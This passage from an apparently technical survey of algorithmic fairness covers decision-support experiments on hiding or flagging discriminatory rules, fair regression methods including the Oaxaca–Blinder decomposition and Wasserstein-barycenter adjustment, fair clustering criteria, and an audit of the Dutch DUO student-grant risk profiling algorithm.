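Conversely, a model that passes a fairness test can still discriminate. Gaps that favor different groups at different income levels can cancel out, as in the earlier loan example, where overall approval rates were equal.

An average can also hide a large gap in a small group. Liu and colleagues trained a Bayes network on the original Canadian census data and compared people with the same education, occupation and working hours. The average gap across these groups fell from 23 points in the data to 3 in the predictions, which is below the limit. But the largest gap within any group rose from 34 points to 98. In that group, the model gave nearly everyone on one side of a protected attribute the favorable prediction and nearly everyone on the other side the unfavorable one. The group contained about 3% of the records, or roughly 20,000 people, so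 chance can't explain the gap.

A useless model can also get a perfect fairness score. On three of the four original datasets, the support vector machine made the same prediction for everyone, so it had no gap between groups. Counterfactual situation testing showed that even a model that is counterfactually fair to a person can treat the people most like that person worse than their counterparts.

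### Hiding discriminatory patterns or flagging them

Many models only produce recommendations for a person, who can discriminate despite a fair recommendation or correct an unfair one. Berendt and Preibusch (2014), in *Better decision support through exploratory discrimination-aware data mining*, tested whether a tool should hide discriminatory patterns from that person or point them out.

They recruited 215 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some played bank clerks who decided on loans. Others worked for an imaginary anti-discrimination agency and judged whether the bank was likely to grant each loan. Everyone read a description of the applicant and saw four rules, each with a bar for how strongly it counted for or against approval. The participants used one of three tools:

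- The ordinary tool displayed all the rules, including two that used sex, age, nationality or marital status.
- The hiding tool displayed only rules without these attributes.
- The flagging tool displayed the same rules as the ordinary one, but with the discriminatory rules in red.

The study had six conditions with 32 to 41 people each. After three practice cases, participants decided six more and rated 12 possible reasons for each decision as favorable, unfavorable or irrelevant. Berendt and Preibusch designed the cases so that counting the discriminatory rules would lead to the opposite of the correct answer.

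In both roles, people made significantly more correct decisions with the hiding or flagging tool than with the ordinary one. Hiding and flagging differed in the reasons people gave. Bank clerks gave more accurate and less discriminatory reasons with the hiding tool. With the flagging tool, agency workers were better at identifying the factors in the rules, although its advantage over hiding (p = 0.02) missed the 1% significance level that Berendt and Preibusch used elsewhere. That measure counted only factors on the screen, so the hiding tool's score didn't fall for concealing the discriminatory rules, which an agency would most want to see.

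In each case, between 3% and 14% of the bank clerks with the hiding tool still gave at least one discriminatory reason. The applicant's description mentioned protected attributes, and some participants apparently inferred others, for example by assuming that an applicant with children was married.

The experiment probably makes hiding look easier than it is. Users of the hiding tool could add up all the rules, while the others had to leave two out. The rules were invented, with attributes assigned mostly at random, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a harmless-looking rule contains a proxy. Participants weren't professionals, worked from static pictures of a tool, and had clear instructions not to discriminate by the four attributes. In practice, using such an attribute is sometimes lawful, and a clerk may have to judge when.

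In a later experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or loan (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Some participants had no AI advice, some had advice from a "fair" model trained without gender and nationality, and some had advice from a model that used both and favored men and Germans.

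The professionals followed the two models about equally often. Without advice, they tended to favor women and Germans. They no longer favored women when advised by the fair model, and they favored men when advised by the other one. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality, and people's own preferences influenced their choices as much with either model as without one. As in the earlier experiment, decision-makers could still see on their screens an attribute that had been removed from the model.

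Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested a weaker form of flagging. Participants predicted whether borrowers would repay on time, with advice from a model deliberately biased against women or against people from women's colleges. Some also saw an explanation of how much each attribute had contributed to the advice. The explanations helped them notice bias when the attribute was gender, but not when it was the college. In both cases, the explanations made them more likely to accept the biased advice and made their decisions less fair.

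An explicit warning worked better for the proxy. When Goyal and colleagues told participants that the model was biased and which colleges were associated with women, they recognized the unfairness more often and made more favorable predictions for the disadvantaged group. This fits the earlier experiment, in which the ordinary tool also displayed the discriminatory rules but didn't mark them, and led to the worst decisions. A bank would have to discover which of a real model's attributes are proxies before it could give such a warning.

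## Regression: fairness when the outcome is a number

A bank that approves a loan must also decide how much to lend and at what interest rate. These outcomes are numbers, as are wages, insurance prices and risk scores, so predicting them is a regression task. Regression has no favorable class, so an analyst has no approval rates to compare. The simplest substitute is the mean difference, the average outcome in one group minus the average in the other. But two groups can have the same average and different distributions. If one man earns $20,000 and another $80,000, while two women earn $50,000 each, the mean difference is zero, although the best-paid and worst-paid employees are both men.

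People also use numeric scores to make many yes-or-no decisions. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) note in *Fair Regression* that practitioners often prefer scores and resist tools that recommend a decision, because such tools limit their autonomy. The developer of a score may not know what cutoff people will use.

### Splitting a pay gap

Economists were looking for discrimination in wages long before data mining existed. One of their methods is the traditional regression described earlier, which includes the protected attribute:

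log wage = β₀ + β · X + δ · F,

where X stands for qualifications such as education and experience, and F is 1 for women and 0 for men. A δ of −0.10 means that women earn about 10% less than men with the same recorded qualifications.

Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published another method in 1973. The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition fits one wage equation for men and another for women, then splits the gap between their average wages:

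Ȳ_m − Ȳ_f = (X̄_m − X̄_f) · β_m + X̄_f · (β_m − β_f).

The first term is the explained difference, which comes from men's and women's different qualifications. The second is the unexplained difference, which arises because the same qualifications earn men and women different amounts.

Suppose a company pays men $30,000 plus $2,000 for each year of experience, and women $28,000 plus $1,500 for each year. The men average ten years of experience and the women six, so average pay is $50,000 for men and $37,000 for women. The men's four extra years of experience, valued at the men's rate, explain $8,000 of the $13,000 gap and leave $5,000 unexplained.

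As with the fair approval rate in the loan table, the answer depends on the standard. Experience explains only $6,000 by the women's formula and $7,000 by the average of the two formulas. With the average, the remaining $6,000 consists of the $3,500 too much that the men receive and the $2,500 too little that the women receive. *The challenge of measuring labor market discrimination against women* (Oaxaca, 2007) calls these parts favoritism and pure discrimination.

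Another common standard is a single regression on all employees. Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, recommends always including sex as a variable, because otherwise the coefficient on experience includes part of the effect of sex. Suppose the company has equal numbers of men and women, and experience has a standard deviation of four years in each group. If sex is left out, the coefficient on experience is $2,050 per year, which is more than either sex receives, and the explained part grows to $8,200.

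When the regression includes sex, the coefficient for sex is −$6,000. That figure is an average, and the gap grows with experience. A woman with no experience earns $2,000 less than a man with none, but after 20 years the difference is $12,000.

The coefficient can also be misleading, as approval rates can, because the analyst omitted an attribute or controlled for one they shouldn't have. The standard dispute is whether to control for occupation. Oaxaca explains that analysts who think women freely chose their occupations will control for it, while those who think discrimination steered women into those jobs will not.

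Wage records cover only people with jobs, and women who take jobs may differ from those who don't, which can also affect estimates of discrimination. Oaxaca describes a study of Israeli professionals of Western origin in which men earned roughly 30% more than women. Discrimination accounted for 65% of the gap when the researchers treated the effect of who works as a separate component, and 38% when they divided that effect between the explained and discriminatory parts.

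Even a correct estimate of a pay gap doesn't identify its cause. Ransom and Oaxaca studied a US company that had lost a lawsuit over sex discrimination. Pay affected women's decisions to leave less than men's, so the company could profit by paying women less. The pay gap they predicted from this difference alone was very close to the one they measured by conventional methods.

Choosing a remedy is as awkward here as it was for the ten refused women in the loan table. A raise of $5,000 for every woman would close the unexplained gap on average, but by the men's formula, a woman with no experience is underpaid by $2,000 and one with 12 years by $8,000. The company could instead pay each woman what the men's formula predicts. That would erase individual differences that the company still rewards among men, and might cut some women's pay. A third option is to start with the pay the men's formula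 predicts and add or subtract the amount by which each woman now earns more or less than the women's formula predicts. Oaxaca notes that some women could still lose pay, and if the company gives raises only to the others, it spends more than the underpayment it set out to correct.

When a model produces the outcomes, an analyst can inspect the model itself. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* presents algorithms that search a model for a component that correlates closely with the protected attribute and causally influences the predictions.

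### Equal means and equal distributions

Suppose a model predicts 2, 4 and 6 for three men and 1, 2 and 3 for three women. The means are 4 and 2. A developer can equalize them by subtracting 1 from each man's prediction and adding 1 to each woman's, or can make the two sets of predictions identical:

| | Men | Women | Mean difference | Largest gap at any cutoff | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
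| Original | 2, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 67 points | – |
| Equal means | 1, 3, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 33 points | 1.00 |
| Equal distributions | 1.5, 3, 4.5 | 1.5, 3, 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.17 |

With equal means, a bank that lends to everyone above 4.5 would still approve one man and no women. The fifth column gives the largest such gap in approval rates that any cutoff could produce, which statisticians call the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Statistical parity, which much of this literature calls demographic parity, requires it to be zero:

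P(f ≤ t | S = 1) = P(f ≤ t | S = 0) for every t,

where f is the prediction. Any cutoff then gives both groups the same approval rate. In this example the stricter criterion changes the predictions only slightly more than equal means do.

### Constraints during training

Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) were the first to study linear regression under constraints that control the effect of an attribute such as sex. To preserve differences explained by legitimate attributes, they grouped people into strata by propensity score, which is the probability that a person belongs to the protected group given those attributes. Within each stratum, men and women have roughly the same mix of legitimate attributes, and the model must give both the same average prediction.

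If income is the only legitimate attribute in the loan table, an applicant's propensity to be a woman is 20% at the higher income level and 80% at the lower one, so the strata are the income levels. A model that sets average credit limits of $10,000 and $4,000 at the two levels, for both sexes, satisfies the constraint, even though men get $8,800 on average and women $5,200. A plain mean-difference constraint would forbid this gap. Ogura and Takeda (2020) make the same objection to the plain constraint, and prove that their own models, also based on propensity scores, outperform it when accuracy is measured by squared error.

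A second version of the method requires the model's errors to balance, so that it doesn't underestimate one group more than the other. Like equalized odds, this protects only weakly against past discrimination, because a model that perfectly reproduces unfairly low wages for women would meet this requirement.

Zhao and Chen compared both versions with their rank-based method on weekly crime rates in Chicago. They measured the chance that a random record from a mostly black neighborhood had a higher value than one from elsewhere, where 50% indicates no difference. It was 73% in the data. Equal means within strata gave 69% to 80%, depending on the number of strata, and balanced errors gave 81% or 82%. The rank-based method gave 49.5%. The comparison favors the rank-based method because the measure includes explained differences, which Calders and colleagues deliberately permit. The measure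 also does not detect differences in spread. For example, predictions of 1, 3, 5 for one group and 2, 3, 4 for the other score 50%.

Agarwal and colleagues aim at the whole distribution. They minimize the average error subject to

|P(f ≥ z | S = s) − P(f ≥ z)| ≤ ε for every group s and every cutoff z.

There are infinitely many possible cutoffs for a number, so they check a grid of them, 40 in their experiments. Deciding whether the prediction is at least a given cutoff is a yes-or-no classification. They can therefore use the two-player game described earlier for classification, with a penalty for each group at each cutoff.

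Their other criterion, bounded group loss, sets a limit on the average error in each group:

E[loss | S = s] ≤ ζ for every s.

Suppose a model's salary predictions are off by $2,000 on average for men and $5,000 for women, and the limit on each group's average error is $3,000. The developer has to improve the predictions for women but doesn't have to worsen those for men, which equalized odds can require. If no model meets the limit, the developer needs more data about women or more informative attributes. As with balanced errors, though, a model can meet this criterion by accurately predicting unfair wages.

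Agarwal and colleagues tested only statistical parity. On US census incomes and law students' grades, their method greatly reduced the gap between groups' predictions with little loss of accuracy. It lost more accuracy when predicting crime rates in US communities.

### Matching distributions

Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, found a formula for the most accurate predictions that satisfy statistical parity exactly. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. For a person in group s whose ordinary prediction is f, the fair prediction is

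g = Σ p_r · Q_r(F_s(f)), summed over all groups r.

F_s(f) is the person's rank, the share of their own group with predictions no higher than theirs. Q_r gives the prediction at that rank in group r, and p_r is that group's share of the population. In the small example, the middle man has a prediction of 4 and the middle woman has a prediction of 2. If the groups are of equal size, both get 3. If three quarters of the population were men, both would get 3.5.

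The adjustment comes after training, so it works with any regression model. It requires the attributes and groups of additional people, but not their true outcomes. Chzhen and colleagues prove that the expected gap at the worst cutoff is at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the number of these additional people in the smaller group. Guaranteeing an expected gap below ten points therefore takes about 3,600 people in that group. With 100 women, as in the loan file, the bound guarantees only that the expected gap is at most about 60 points.

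They tested the method on five datasets. These are the results with random forests, where "added error" is the increase in squared error over an ordinary forest:

| Prediction | Protected attribute | Gap, ordinary forest | Agarwal and colleagues: gap (added error) | Chzhen and colleagues: gap (added error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community crime rate | Race | 45 points | 13 (45%) | 8 (65%) |
| Law students' grades | Race | 11 points | 4 (9%) | 2 (39%) |
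| Young people's grades | Race | 55 points | 7 (18%) | 3 (27%) |
| Portuguese pupils' grades | Gender | 45 points | 7 (8%) | 2 (16%) |
| University grades | Gender | 10 points | 2 (7%) | 1 (14%) |

In every case, matching distributions closes more of the gap but also reduces accuracy more. For law students, the added error looks high for an initial gap of only 11 points, so some of that error may come from estimating the distributions.

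The formula treats people at the same rank in different groups as equally deserving, which implies that the whole difference between groups is unfair. It also requires each person's protected attribute at prediction time, so it faces the same legal objection as separate cutoffs. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) studies the trade-off between fairness and accuracy when the model cannot use that attribute.

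Ties cause a further problem because the method breaks them at random. Suppose the bank's income-only model predicts a 70% chance of approval for higher-income applicants and 25% for the rest. After the adjustment, a randomly chosen quarter of the higher-income men keep their 70%, while the other three quarters fall to 47.5%.

### Settling for less than full parity

Research in 2025 and 2026 builds on this result. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) describes the best fair predictor as the best unrestricted predictor followed by a transport map, so a developer can work on accuracy first and adjust the outputs later.

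Several papers relax the criterion. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) argues that full parity often greatly reduces accuracy in parts of the distribution that nobody is worried about, and requires parity only at chosen points, such as the median or a policy threshold. In the small example, suppose only the share of people at or above 3.5 matters. Two men and no women qualify. Lowering the middle man from 4 to just under 3.5 and raising the top woman from 3 to 3.5 means one man and one woman qualify, with an average squared change of 0.08, compared with 1.17 for full parity. The top man still has 6 and the top woman 3.5, so this approach is sensible only if the threshold is what matters.

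*Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) enforces parity everywhere above a threshold, which would cover that difference at the top. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) allows approximate parity among several groups and compares the groups by their quantiles, the predictions at each rank.

A developer can also move every prediction only part of the way to the common distribution. Moving a fraction 1 − √α of the way leaves a share α of the original unfairness, measured as squared distance. For α = 1/4, the predictions move halfway, to 1.75, 3.5 and 5.25 for men and 1.25, 2.5 and 3.75 for women. This removes three quarters of the unfairness and makes only a quarter of the squared change in predictions that a full move would make. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) uses this result and extends optimal transport from parity to causal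 definitions of fairness.

### Crime forecasts in Chicago

Zhao and Chen (2020) combine discovering discrimination with preventing it in few-shot regression, where a model must learn a new task from a handful of examples. Their data cover 801 Chicago census tracts in 2015, with 52 weekly records for each, and include crime, poverty, businesses and the ethnic makeup of the population.

For discovery, they used a program called TETRAD to build a causal network. Crime counts depended directly on total population, the share of African American residents, the share of households in poverty, and the number of businesses. Zhao and Chen then sorted every variable into low, medium and high. Within each task, they took each crime level and each pair of levels of an ethnic group's population share, and calculated the risk difference. They counted a difference of at most five percentage points as fair,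 and required 80% of the comparisons to be fair. All four groups fell far short:

| Population share | Fair comparisons |
|---|---|
| African American | 22.2% |
| Asian | 40.7% |
| Other ethnicity | 40.7% |
| American Indian | 46.9% |

The test is much too strict for small samples. If a task had 26 records at each of two levels, and every crime level were equally likely, chance alone would produce a difference above five points about two-thirds of the time, so perfectly fair data would score around 34%. The calculation also doesn't adjust for poverty or population, although both influence crime in the causal network.

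For prevention, Zhao and Chen adapted MAML, a method that trains a model on many tasks to find starting parameters from which it can learn a new task quickly. For each task, the program takes K examples and adjusts the parameters to reduce

prediction error + λ · (mean difference − c),

where c is the permitted difference and λ the weight of the penalty. It then measures the adjusted model's error on other records from the same task and uses that to improve the starting parameters.

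They trained on 501 tracts, set aside 100 for validation and tested on 200, with K at 5, 10 or 20. They also ran the method on 12,000 artificial datasets in which the protected group's average outcome was one to five units higher. In both tests, the constraint reduced the mean difference but slightly increased the errors. Ordinary MAML did not control the mean difference. More examples improved both fairness and accuracy.

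The discovery step contributed little to this model beyond identifying the African American share as the attribute to protect. The constraint did not use the causal network, and the model treated the other three population shares as ordinary inputs, even though they had also failed the fairness test.

A mean difference can also be undefined with so few examples, because they may all come from the same group. With two equally common groups, this happens to five random examples one time in 16. The Chicago data probably have this problem at any K. Zhao and Chen labeled a record by whether more than 70% of the tract's residents were black, which is unlikely to change from week to week. In their rank-based study of the same data, the two groups contain 13,676 and 27,976 records, exactly 263 × 52 and 538 × 52, which suggests that every tract belongs entirely to one group. If so, no mean difference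 exists within a tract, and it is unclear what the constraint controlled in the Chicago test. The rank-based method avoids this problem because it ranks the records of all tracts together.

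## Clustering: fair groupings, and clustering as a search for bias

A bank might sort its customers into segments and offer each segment a different loan package. A city might divide its homes into areas and build one school in each. Both are clustering problems, in which a program sorts people into groups without preset labels. The usual methods choose a fixed number of centers, *k*, and assign each person to one. The k-median method minimizes the sum of people's distances to their centers, and k-means minimizes the sum of the squared distances. Distance can mean how far a child travels to school, or how much a customer differs from the typical member of a segment.

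Clustering "does not have a well defined ground truth", according to a remark by the computer scientist Shai Ben-David that Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues (2024) quote in *Fair Clustering*. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but nobody learns which segment a customer truly belonged to. Equalized odds compares people with the same true outcome, so it has no direct counterpart in clustering. Researchers have instead defined fairness by who shares a cluster with whom, or by how close people are to their cluster centers.

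### Balance and fairlets

Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets*, started this line of research with a measure called balance. If a cluster contains red and blue points, which stand for members of two groups, its balance is

min(red / blue, blue / red).

A cluster with equal numbers of each color has a balance of 1, and a cluster with only one color has a balance of 0. A clustering's balance is that of its least balanced cluster. If the bank divided the 200 applicants in the loan table by income, each cluster would contain 80 people of one sex and 20 of the other, so the balance would be 0.25.

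Balance resembles statistical parity. If everyone in a cluster gets the same loan package, and every cluster has the same mix of men and women, then men and women receive each package at the same rate.

Balance can be expensive, however. Suppose there are red points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and blue points at 10, 11 and 12, and *k* is 2. Ordinary k-median puts the centers at 1 and 11. The total distance is only 4, but the colors are completely separate. Now suppose each cluster must have as many red points as blue ones. The best center for such a cluster lies between its red and blue points, and the cluster's cost is then the sum of its blue positions minus the sum of its red ones. Over all clusters, this comes to

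(10 + 11 + 12) − (0 + 1 + 2) = 30,

whichever red points share a cluster with which blue ones. The price of fairness is the cost of the cheapest fair clustering divided by the cost of the cheapest ordinary one, which here is 30 / 4 = 7.5.

In a balanced clustering, some points have to join a center that isn't their nearest, so ordinary algorithms don't work directly. Chierichetti and colleagues get around this with fairlets, which are small sets of points that already have the required mix:

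1. Divide the points into fairlets as cheaply as possible. For equal numbers, each fairlet is one red point and one blue point. On the line, the program could pair 0 with 10, 1 with 11, and 2 with 12, for a total distance of 30.
2. Choose one point to represent each fairlet, such as the red points 0, 1 and 2.
3. Run an ordinary clustering algorithm on the representatives. It could put 0 in one cluster and 1 and 2 in the other.
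4. Add every other point to its representative's cluster. The clusters are now {0, 10} and {1, 2, 11, 12}.

Any combination of balanced fairlets is balanced, so the third step needs no fairness constraint. With centers at 0 and 2, the total distance in this example is 30, the lowest possible. In general, for equal numbers of each color, the method guarantees a total distance (the k-median objective) at most about 3.7 times the lowest possible for a balanced clustering.

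A developer can also set a lower minimum balance, such as 1/3. A fairlet then contains one point of one color and up to three of the other. Finding the most compact fairlets of this kind is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it quickly in every case, so Chierichetti and colleagues use an approximation.

They tested the method on samples of 600 to 1,000 diabetes patients, bank customers and US census records, and required a balance of at least 0.5 by gender or marital status. They used k-median and k-center, which minimizes the largest distance from any person to their center. In four of the six tests, ordinary clustering produced clusters with only one group once *k* was large enough. The distance that each method minimizes was larger for the fair clusterings in every test, although the study shows the increase only in graphs. As *k* increased, this distance leveled off at the corresponding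 distance within the fairlets.

The same thing happens on the line. The ordinary cost falls to 3 with three clusters and to 2 with four, but the balanced cost stays at 30, so the price of fairness rises from 7.5 to 10 and then to 15.

### More groups and better guarantees

Later versions of the problem allow more than two groups. *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale* (2026) handles several protected attributes at once and requires a minimum balance for each. *Generalizing Fair Clustering to Multiple Groups* (2025) starts from an existing clustering and looks for the closest one in which every cluster has the same mix as the population. It measures closeness by counting the pairs of people who are together in one clustering and apart in the other. In the line example, every balanced clustering changes 9 of the 15 pairs, so a small change can't produce balance.

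Developers can also set a lower and an upper limit on each group's share of every cluster. *A (3+ε)-Approximation for Fair k-Means and a Matching Lower Bound* (Cheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) improves the best guarantee for this version of k-means when the number of attributes is fixed. The sum of squared distances from points to their cluster centers is now guaranteed to be within about three times the lowest possible, down from about five. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor below 3, even for points on a line, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

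Their algorithm may split a person between clusters. Assigning each person to a single cluster afterwards doesn't worsen the clustering objective, but a cluster can miss its limits by up to two people, or more if the groups overlap.

All these guarantees compare an algorithm's result with the optimal *fair* clustering. A better algorithm can get closer to that optimum but can't improve on it, so the total in the line example would still be 30.

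### When balance helps nobody

Suppose the six points are homes along a road, with distances in kilometers, and the city wants to build two equally good schools. With schools at 1 and 11, no child travels more than one kilometer. If the city instead uses the balanced clusters and puts each school halfway between its red and blue pupils, at 5 and 6.5, every child travels at least 4.5 kilometers. If families care only about distance, the balanced clusters make every child worse off. Dickerson and colleagues make this argument with a similar example, which they note is realistic because members of the same racial group often live near each other.

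The burden can also be very unequal. With schools at 0 and 2, the same balanced clusters have a total distance of 30, but the red children travel a total of one kilometer and the blue children 29. With schools at 10 and 11, the figures are reversed. Both solutions are optimal under the k-median criterion, so a program could return either one. Dickerson and colleagues point out that researchers rarely measure the price of fairness separately for each group.

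A city may value mixed schools for their own sake, so some extra travel may be worthwhile. Dickerson and colleagues illustrate this with two regions. A pupil's benefit is 3*r* minus the distance traveled, plus up to 3*r* for attending an evenly mixed school, where *r* is a fixed distance. Mixing requires journeys of 7*r* in one region but much shorter ones in the other. The average benefit is at most 2*r* whether the city requires balance everywhere or ignores it everywhere. Mixing pupils only where the journeys are short raises the average to at least 3*r*. A fixed balance requirement can't produce this arrangement because it applies equally to both regions.

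Balance can also defeat the purpose of a grouping. *Fair Clustering via Equitable Group Representations* (Abbasi, Bhaskara and Venkatasubramanian, 2020) gives the example of voting districts. If a party has 60% of the voters and every district has the same mix, that party wins every seat. Spreading a party's opponents across districts is a form of gerrymandering called cracking.

The clusters can cause further problems when an analyst uses them for another task. Some fraud checks, for example, flag records unusually far from their cluster's center. With balanced clusters and centers at 0 and 2, such a check would flag all three blue points, even though each has close neighbors.

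### Equal cost for each group

Abbasi and colleagues define fairness by how well the cluster centers serve each group. Their method minimizes the average distance to a center for whichever group has the larger average. They don't simply require equal averages, because groups can have equal averages even when all of them are served badly.

Ghadiri, Samadi and Vempala (2020), in *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering*, independently proposed the same idea for k-means. The standard program, Lloyd's algorithm, alternates between assigning each point to the nearest center and moving each center to the average of its points. Their version, Fair-Lloyd, changes only the second step. With two groups, the best center for a cluster lies on the line between the two groups' average positions in that cluster. Fair-Lloyd searches these lines for the centers that minimize the larger of the two groups' average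 squared distances to their centers, which usually makes the two distances equal.

In tests by Ghadiri and colleagues, ordinary k-means had an average cost up to 15% higher for women than for men in US census data, and up to 12% higher for less educated people in credit data. Fair-Lloyd removed both gaps while raising the overall cost by at most 2.2% on the census data and 0.3% on the credit data. These increases are far smaller than in the line example, but the fairness criterion is also different. In the same tests, Fair-Lloyd didn't produce balanced clusters, and a method for balanced clusters didn't equalize the groups' costs.

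Equal average cost may not be the right aim if one group lives in a single apartment block and the other is spread across a county. If there is only one center to place, minimizing the larger average favors the spread-out group, although a center at the block would reduce its residents' distances almost to zero. Abbasi and colleagues therefore offer a second measure, which divides each group's cost by the lowest cost it could have if the centers served only that group. They argue informally that the two measures conflict unless the groups' lowest costs are equal, much as statistical parity and equalized odds conflict when base rates differ.

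### Proportional fairness

*Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019) defines fairness without using protected groups. If a city has *n* residents and builds *k* parks, which stand for cluster centers, any *n*/*k* residents are entitled to a park of their own. The clustering is unfair if that many residents would all be closer to some other site than to any existing park. The paper calls such a group a blocking coalition.

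In their example, a third of the residents live in a large suburb and the rest in two small, dense neighborhoods close to each other. Minimizing the total distance can put two parks in the suburb and leave the neighborhoods to share one, which makes each neighborhood a blocking coalition.

A solution without blocking coalitions doesn't always exist. Suppose six people live in two distant groups of three, and the city can open three centers, so at least one group gets at most one center. The distances within that group can form a cycle, so that whichever site the city chooses, two of the three people would be half as far from another site. Those two are a third of the population, which entitles them to one of the three centers, so they form a blocking coalition.

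Chen and colleagues therefore settle for an approximation, which they find with an algorithm called Greedy Capture. It grows circles around all possible sites at the same speed. When a circle contains *n*/*k* people who have no center yet, the algorithm opens a center there and sets those people aside. The circles around open centers keep growing and take in anyone else they reach. This guarantees that no coalition could reduce all its members' distances by a factor of more than 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

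They also proved that no method can guarantee a factor below 2. For general distances, nobody narrowed this range for seven years, until Cookson, Deltl and Oh (2026) used a computer search to raise the lower limit to 2.1508 in *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering*. Better results are possible in special cases. *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space* (2026) first finds a solution that uses fractions of centers and has no blocking coalition, then converts it to whole centers, losing a factor of 2. *Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering* (2026) covers people who care about both the center and the other members of their cluster, as pupils might.

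The criterion protects a disadvantaged group only if its members are numerous and similar enough to want the same center. If the bank divides its 200 applicants into five segments, a coalition needs 40 people, so the 20 higher-income women couldn't form one by themselves. Large groups can also get less than their share. In an example from *Proportionally Representative Clustering* (2023), a city opens 11 centers for a large group at one point and a small group at another. The large group deserves ten centers, but the criterion is satisfied if it gets only one, because everyone in the group is then at distance zero. One center would clearly be inadequate if the centers were schools with limited places.

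### Fairness to individuals

Individual fairness has two meanings in clustering, one of which concerns how far each person is from a center. *A Center in Your Neighborhood* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2019) starts from the idea that a rural resident can't expect a hospital as close as a city resident can. For *n* people and *k* centers, it defines a person's neighborhood radius as the smallest distance within which *n*/*k* people live, including that person, and asks for a center within that radius. This isn't always possible, but the paper's algorithm guarantees everyone a center within twice the radius. On address data from two US counties, standard clustering methods did worse than this algorithm by that measure.

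*Distributional Individual Fairness in Clustering* (Anderson, Das and colleagues, 2020) instead requires similar people to have similar chances of joining each cluster, which is closer to individual fairness in lending. Balanced clusters can violate this requirement. In the example of points on a line, the red point at 0 is grouped with a blue point ten units away, while its neighbors at 1 and 2 stay together. The paper's method gives each person a probability of joining each cluster, then uses those probabilities to draw one at random. Two similar people can still land in different clusters on any one draw, so the method suits repeated decisions, such as product recommendations, better than one-time decisions, such as assigning a school place.

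The two clusterings of the line get almost opposite results under these criteria:

| Criterion | Ordinary clusters, centers at 1 and 11 | Balanced clusters, centers at 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | 0 | 1 |
| Average distance | Red 0.67, blue 0.67 | Red 0.33, blue 9.67 |
| Blocking coalition | None | The three blue points, which are all closer to 11 |
| Largest distance to a center, as a multiple of neighborhood radius | 0.5 | 9 |

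The right fairness criterion depends on what the clusters are for. Balance makes sense if each cluster receives a different benefit, such as a loan package. The other criteria make more sense if people only need a center nearby.

### The audit of Dutch student grants

Clustering can also be used to search for bias. Rule mining requires an analyst to name the protected groups first, but a clustering program can look for groups with unusual outcomes in records that contain no protected attribute. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested this approach on a case where discrimination was already known.

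Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, checked whether students who received a grant for living away from their parents really did so. It decided whom to investigate using a simple formula that gave higher risk scores to younger students, students in vocational education and students who lived near their parents. For example, a 21-year-old who lived three kilometers from their parents would normally score 78 in the lowest level of vocational education and 52 at university. DUO treated scores of 60 or more as high-risk.

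The formula didn't use ethnicity, but it contributed to indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background (those born outside Europe or with at least one parent born there). In 2024, the Dutch government apologized and announced €61 million in compensation.

Holstege and colleagues used a method called hierarchical bias-aware clustering, which Joanna Misztal-Radecka and Bipin Indurkhya had developed for recommendation systems. It works as follows:

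1. Put everyone in one cluster and choose an outcome to examine, in this case whether DUO's formula labeled a student high-risk.
2. Find the cluster in which this outcome varies most, and split it in two by grouping students with similar attributes.
3. Keep the split if both parts are large enough.
4. Repeat until no further split is possible.

To guard against chance differences, Holstege and colleagues formed the clusters on 80% of the records and tested the differences on the other 20%, correcting for multiple tests. In simulations, these precautions prevented false findings.

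The main dataset covered the 248,649 students who received the grant in 2014. The researchers left out 34,050 students without a usable risk score, often because DUO didn't know how far they lived from their parents. The program divided the rest into three clusters:

| Cluster | Students | Labeled high-risk | Estimated share with a non-European background | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
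| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | University students, usually living far from their parents |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | Students in higher professional education |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | Vocational students, often living near their parents |

The estimates in the second-to-last column come from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office. It supplied the number of students with a non-European background for each combination of education, age band and distance band, but no information about individuals. Since all students with the same combination belong to the same cluster, the estimates should be fairly accurate apart from rounding. The 2019 data gave a similar result, with two clusters. In one, 17% of students were high-risk and an estimated 14% had a non-European background. In the other, 46% were high-risk and an estimated 36% had a non-European background.

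The 2014 figures also allow a rough estimate of the overall disparity. If background made no further difference within each cluster, the formula would have labeled about 28% of students with a non-European background as high-risk, compared with 18% of other students. The real gap could be larger or smaller, because background and risk scores are also correlated within clusters.

### What the clusters cannot show

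The clusters were almost bound to differ in risk, because the program formed them from education, age and distance, the same attributes that DUO's formula used to calculate the risk scores. The significance tests add little, because they only rule out chance, which plays hardly any part in a fixed formula.

The evidence of a disparity by migration background comes from the official statistics. From the tool alone, an auditor would have learned that DUO singled out vocational students who lived near their parents, but would have needed other knowledge to suspect a link with migration background. Holstege and colleagues therefore describe the tool as a starting point for human experts.

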